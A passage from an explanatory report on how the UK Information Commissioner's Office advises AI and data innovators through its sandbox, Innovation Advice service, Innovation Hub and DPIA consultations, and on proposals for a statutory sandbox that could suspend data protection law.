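| FlyingBinary: online support for mental health patients | Gave feedback on the early design of a framework on children's best interests | Named document, no specific change |
| Smart Data Foundry: research using financial data | Provided an example of synthetic data that "fed into" guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies | General claim on a named subject |
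| Onfido: bias in face matching | "Fed into" the AI guidance | General claim |
| NHS Digital: patients' consent to share health data | "Fed into" guidance on special category data | General claim |
| Heathrow Airport: facial recognition for passengers | "Will impact" guidance on explicit consent and facial recognition | Forecast |
| Good With: AI financial assistant | Improved staff knowledge of sensitive data that users volunteer | No guidance credited |

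Synthetic data is artificial data that imitates real records. The ICO says it received Smart Data Foundry's example after publishing the draft guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, so any effect should appear as a difference between the draft and the final text. The claim about NHS Digital is harder to check because the ICO gives neither a date nor a topic within the guidance.

The ICO credits the Good With project only with improving its internal knowledge, and the project had no visible effect on guidance. Good With's chatbot was meant to help people aged 18 to 24 with their finances, but users could type anything into it, including details of their health. Good With planned to remove such details automatically. The ICO pointed out that collecting and deleting data is still processing. If a company can foresee that people will volunteer special category data, it needs a legal condition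 for handling it and should tell users what not to enter. This advice would be useful to almost anyone running a chatbot.

### What happened to the forecasts

Heathrow wanted to offer passengers facial recognition at check-in, bag drops and boarding gates. In 2021, the ICO predicted that this work would affect its guidance on collecting explicit consent and on using facial recognition, both in general and at ports. The ICO's list of 2023 changes to its AI guidance includes neither subject, and the 2024 review, which covers a later group of projects, does not mention Heathrow. The project may have influenced other ICO guidance, but neither document confirms the prediction.

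NHS Digital's project was forecast to influence future work on the research exemption, the special rules for using personal data in research. By 2024 the ICO had published guidance on those rules, and sandbox staff used it to advise Our Future Health, a large medical research programme. Our Future Health had planned to rely on consent but switched to legitimate interests and the research condition. The guidance clearly influenced this project, but the ICO did not say whether NHS Digital had contributed to the guidance.

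The ICO was also slow to answer the question about AI suppliers. It had promised to address the cloud issues in 2021, but in July 2024 it still described its work on cloud computing as "ongoing". It said that Zamna, a company that checks travel documents before passengers reach the airport, had provided a practical example for this work. Zamna, Our Future Health and a group of banks had also helped it identify common problems with joint controllers (organisations that decide together why and how to use data). Sandbox staff passed these problems on to colleagues reviewing the ICO's policy, but the review had not yet produced a result.

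The ICO measures the sandbox's value to participants more carefully than its influence on guidance. In 2024, it reported average participant scores of 9.1 out of 10 at the application stage and 9.7 at the planning stage. Two participants each estimated that they had saved between £100,000 and £499,999. There is no comparable count of passages that the ICO added or changed because of a project. Both reviews concentrate on successes, so projects from which the ICO learned nothing new, or whose lessons it rejected, would be hard to find in them.

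### AI projects since 2024

More recent projects cannot have influenced the current AI guidance much, because the ICO has hardly changed it since they began. *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the chapter which covers suppliers' roles, still lists its latest update as 15 March 2023. The Cancer Awareness Trust's work on generative AI, which the ICO reported on in March 2026, and West Yorkshire Police's tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse both came too late for that version. Any lessons from these projects would have to appear in newer documents, such as the guidance on automated decisions or the statutory code on AI.

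## Quicker advice, the innovation hub and the planned redesign

The sandbox takes on only a few projects a year, but the ICO runs three other services for organisations planning something new. Its Innovation Advice service answers single questions, its Innovation Hub advises companies through programmes run by other bodies, and its DPIA team helps organisations that have found a serious risk they cannot reduce.

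### Asking a single question

Innovation Advice is open to any organisation that plans to use the personal data of people in the UK in a new product, service or business model that is not yet live. The service began as a public beta test, according to *ICO's Innovation Advice service launches its public beta test*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK.

On the ICO's online form, applicants first say whether their organisation is developing something innovative in the UK and whether it has a query about UK data protection law. They then say whether it has a specific problem that the ICO's published guidance does not clearly resolve. If they answer honestly, every question the ICO accepts concerns something missing or unclear in its guidance.

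The question must also be specific, and the ICO's *Innovation advice service* gives examples. The ICO would accept a question from a business about whether the supplier of a deep-learning system it wants to use is a processor or a controller, if the supplier may use the business's data to improve its model. It would not accept a question from a business that plans "an AI led service" and asks what it must do to comply with the law. A company planning biometric lunch payments in schools can ask whether consent is an appropriate lawful basis, but not what the ICO's position on the idea is.

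Staff contact the organisation within three working days to confirm that they have understood the question. They aim to answer within 10 to 15 working days of the organisation's reply. They may prioritise questions whose answers could change a plan or help many other organisations.

The answer is informal and does not bind anyone. The terms and conditions in the ICO's *Innovation Advice* repeat many of the sandbox's, including that the advice is not an audit or an endorsement and does not prevent enforcement. They contain no equivalent of the sandbox's comfort from enforcement. The ICO does not have to answer, and an organisation needs written permission to show the answer to outsiders other than its own advisers and contractors.

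The ICO says it publishes anonymised versions of all the questions and answers. Its *Previously asked questions* contains 33 questions, of which 12 mention AI. The ICO's page about the service gives no usage figures, so that count is the best available guide to how many organisations have used it. The count may be too low, because the list's latest dated update is from April 2024.

### What the published answers add to the AI guidance

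The ICO's published answers include one to the deep-learning question. A business wanted to offer customers a service that relied on another company's AI, and asked whether that company would be a processor or a controller. The ICO answered that a supplier acting on the business's instructions is a processor. If the supplier also uses the personal data for its own purpose, such as building another model, it is a controller or joint controller for that use.

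The ICO then said the business should set out each party's role in the contract, tell people how it will use their data, and review its lawful basis and the ways people can exercise their rights. The business should also consider removing identifying details before sending data to the supplier.

The ICO had reached the same conclusion about Onfido in 2019, but readers of its final AI guidance have to infer the rule from examples. The published answer is therefore clearer, but it does not extend the law, because the rule follows from the general definition of a controller. In that answer, the ICO referred the business to its general guidance on controllers and processors and did not mention the AI guidance.

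Two more of the published answers apply the same rule. One concerns a company that transcribes phone calls for clients. The ICO thought the company could set its own schedule for deleting recordings and probably remain a processor, but would be a controller for any data it used to train its model.

Another answer is harder to reconcile with the guidance. An organisation wanted to build an internal transcription tool on an open-source model without knowing in detail how the developer had trained it. The ICO replied that data protection law allowed this, though it recommended documented checks. The organisation would not be responsible for the developer's own use of personal data, because the developer was neither its processor nor a joint controller. It would still have to make sure that the model was accurate, fair and secure enough for its own use.

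In its AI guidance, however, the ICO advises organisations to choose a different product if they cannot assess whether a supplier's product would comply with the law. The two pieces of advice are compatible if an organisation can judge a model by testing it, without knowing what went into it. The ICO did not explain how much testing would be enough.

The ICO's answer is sometimes no, as when one company wanted to synthesise three to five seconds of a call handler's voice and play it while its system detected whether a person or an answering machine had picked up. The company hoped to avoid making silent calls, which are also restricted. The ICO replied that the greeting would count as a recording under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, so the company could not use it in marketing calls without the recipient's specific consent. Those regulations are the UK's rules on electronic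 marketing and fall outside the AI guidance.

The ICO may use anonymised information from questions to write guidance, as it may with information from sandbox projects. None of the 33 answers mentions a resulting change to guidance. But published answers give other organisations some of the benefit of new guidance without the wait for a revision.

### Advice through other organisations' programmes

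According to the ICO, its Innovation Hub works with regulators and innovation bodies that run competitions, incubators and "TechSprints" (short events for developing new products), rather than waiting for companies to apply to the ICO. Hub staff mentor participants and advise them on data protection, in a single session or throughout the programme. Partners have included Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

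One AI example is the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems. The ICO supported it together with Innovate UK, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the government's technology department. In its description of the Hub, the ICO names the competition but does not explain what advice it gave, so readers cannot compare that advice with the AI guidance as they can with the advice to Onfido.

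The ICO also took part in the AI and Digital Hub, a separate service with a similar name. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) launched it in April 2024 as a 12-month pilot. The DRCF is a voluntary group of four regulators: the ICO, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to the DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub*, a company could apply if its product was innovative and beneficial, used AI or other digital technology, and raised questions for at least two of these regulators.

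The DRCF gave a sample query about an AI tool that writes product descriptions for online shops and adapts them to each shopper's browsing history. The developer asks:

- whether it or the shop must obtain consent to use the browsing history;
- whether the shop must tell shoppers that AI wrote the descriptions; and
- whether it can work with competitors to prevent offensive or misleading descriptions.

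The ICO covers the question about browsing history, and the CMA covers the one about cooperation between competitors. Without the pilot, the developer would have had to ask each regulator separately and reconcile their answers itself.

The regulators met the applicant, decided whether to accept the query, and aimed to send one joint reply within eight weeks of accepting it. They then published an anonymised case study so other companies could look for an answer before submitting their own query. As with the ICO's own services, the advice was not binding. If a company revealed a plan that might break the law, the regulators would handle the information under their usual procedures.

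### Four services compared

DPIA advice is the only one of the ICO's four services that an organisation may be legally required to use. If its DPIA finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts using the data. The ICO therefore sees an AI developer's DPIA this way only if the developer admits that it cannot control a risk, and a developer that wrongly considers its risks manageable has no duty to consult.

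| Service | Input | Time | Output | Made public | Possible route into guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory Sandbox | Application, then an agreed plan | Up to 12 months | Steers throughout the project | Exit report, normally | Terms allow anonymised use; ICO credits some projects |
| Innovation Advice | One specific question | 10 to 15 working days once staff have confirmed the question | Informal answer | Anonymised question and answer | Terms allow anonymised use |
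| Innovation Hub | Place on a partner's programme | One session or the whole programme | Advice and mentoring | Names of programmes | None stated |
| DPIA advice | DPIA showing a high risk the organisation cannot reduce | Typically eight weeks | Written advice | No routine publication stated | None stated |

The sandbox is the slowest service but leaves the fullest public record, which can be useful even if the participant fails. The Cancer Awareness Trust went into liquidation before the ICO published its report on the trust's generative AI project in March 2026, so the ICO focused the report on lessons for other organisations.

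### Simplifying the services

In *How our approach to regulation is supporting economic growth* (2025), the ICO promised to expand the sandbox and the free advice service, and to use the findings to inform changes to the law. In a later letter, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, then the ministers for technology and business, told 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. The ICO (2026) published its response on 29 May.

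*ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, reports that in that plan the ICO promised to "streamline and rebrand" its innovation and sandbox services so that organisations developing or using AI would find them easier to access and understand. This would change how the ICO presents the services but not the legal weight of its advice. The existing names cause confusion. When Lepper (2026) reported the promise in the local government press, he said the services let organisations test technology "in a controlled environment", which the ICO does not provide.

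Ten days after the ICO's response, the government announced an advisory AI Growth Lab, in which several regulators explain how existing rules apply to new uses of AI. It will begin with legal services and conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property. The ICO (2026) said it would work on this with the Legal Services Board and the regulators of solicitors and licensed conveyancers. The Lab is the closest thing to a successor to the AI and Digital Hub pilot. Like the Hub, it gives companies joint advice, but it concentrates on one sector at a time and includes that sector's own regulators.

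### A sandbox that could suspend the law

The ICO has also studied a much larger change, which could temporarily exempt businesses from particular legal requirements. In January 2026, the ICO (2026) told ministers that it had secured money to examine how businesses might receive this "time-limited derogation". The money came from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that tries to speed up the regulation of new technology. Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* welcomed the idea but noted that several steps remained.

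*Regulatory Sandboxes*, a UK Government pamphlet for businesses, distinguishes advisory sandboxes, which provide guidance within existing rules, from regulatory sandboxes, which temporarily change the rules. By this definition, the ICO's Regulatory Sandbox is advisory.

The ICO published its findings on 30 July, according to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026). It concluded that a statutory sandbox with exemptions from data protection law was feasible but would require an Act of Parliament. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reported that the government and the ICO would also have to preserve the regulator's independence and protect individuals' rights transparently.

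The main argument for exemptions is that some experiments are impossible without them. For example, a company might believe that its medical AI would make fewer mistakes if it kept more patient data than the law allows, but it cannot lawfully test this. The ICO says existing sandboxes are of limited help when a test would use real personal data in ways that push the boundaries of data protection principles. Under the government's plan, a business would agree the scope and safeguards, then test its product on the live market under supervision. Regulators could pause or stop the test. If the results were good, ministers could seek to make the change in the law permanent, so other companies would benefit too.

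The people whose data a company uses in such a test would take on more of the risk, because they could lose a protection that everyone else keeps, and supervision might not undo the harm if sensitive information leaked. The regulator would also be in an awkward position if it helped run experiments that ministers wanted to succeed while remaining responsible for protecting the people involved. A successful trial with a few closely watched companies would be weak evidence that the exemption was safe for everyone.

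Demand appears to be low. The ICO estimated that about 36 organisations could use the scheme through 2040 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*). If it opened in 2027, that would be two or three a year, about half the rate at which projects have entered the existing sandbox. The ICO still expects significant benefits, but these would probably depend on a few trials leading to wider changes in the law.

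The ICO had also planned a citizens' jury to examine public attitudes. In July it concluded that the scheme would need public trust, so that people could support useful innovations without fearing for their rights. It also promised to make its existing sandbox faster, with "clearer outputs and conclusions" for participants. This change is more modest than the exemptions but could help more organisations, and the ICO can make it without new legislation.

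Several of the people and institutions behind these plans are no longer in place. John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June, and the new government under Andy Burnham abolished the technology department, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The government has nevertheless kept the policy of legal exemptions. In September, the Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the Regulating for Growth Bill would provide sandbox powers ready to use in 2027. The examples in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) include medical treatments, delivery robots and autonomous ships, but not exemptions from data protection law. However, the pamphlet proposes using the powers for AI across the economy, and many such tests would involve personal data. The ICO has left the government to decide whether a sandbox should be able to suspend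 data protection law.
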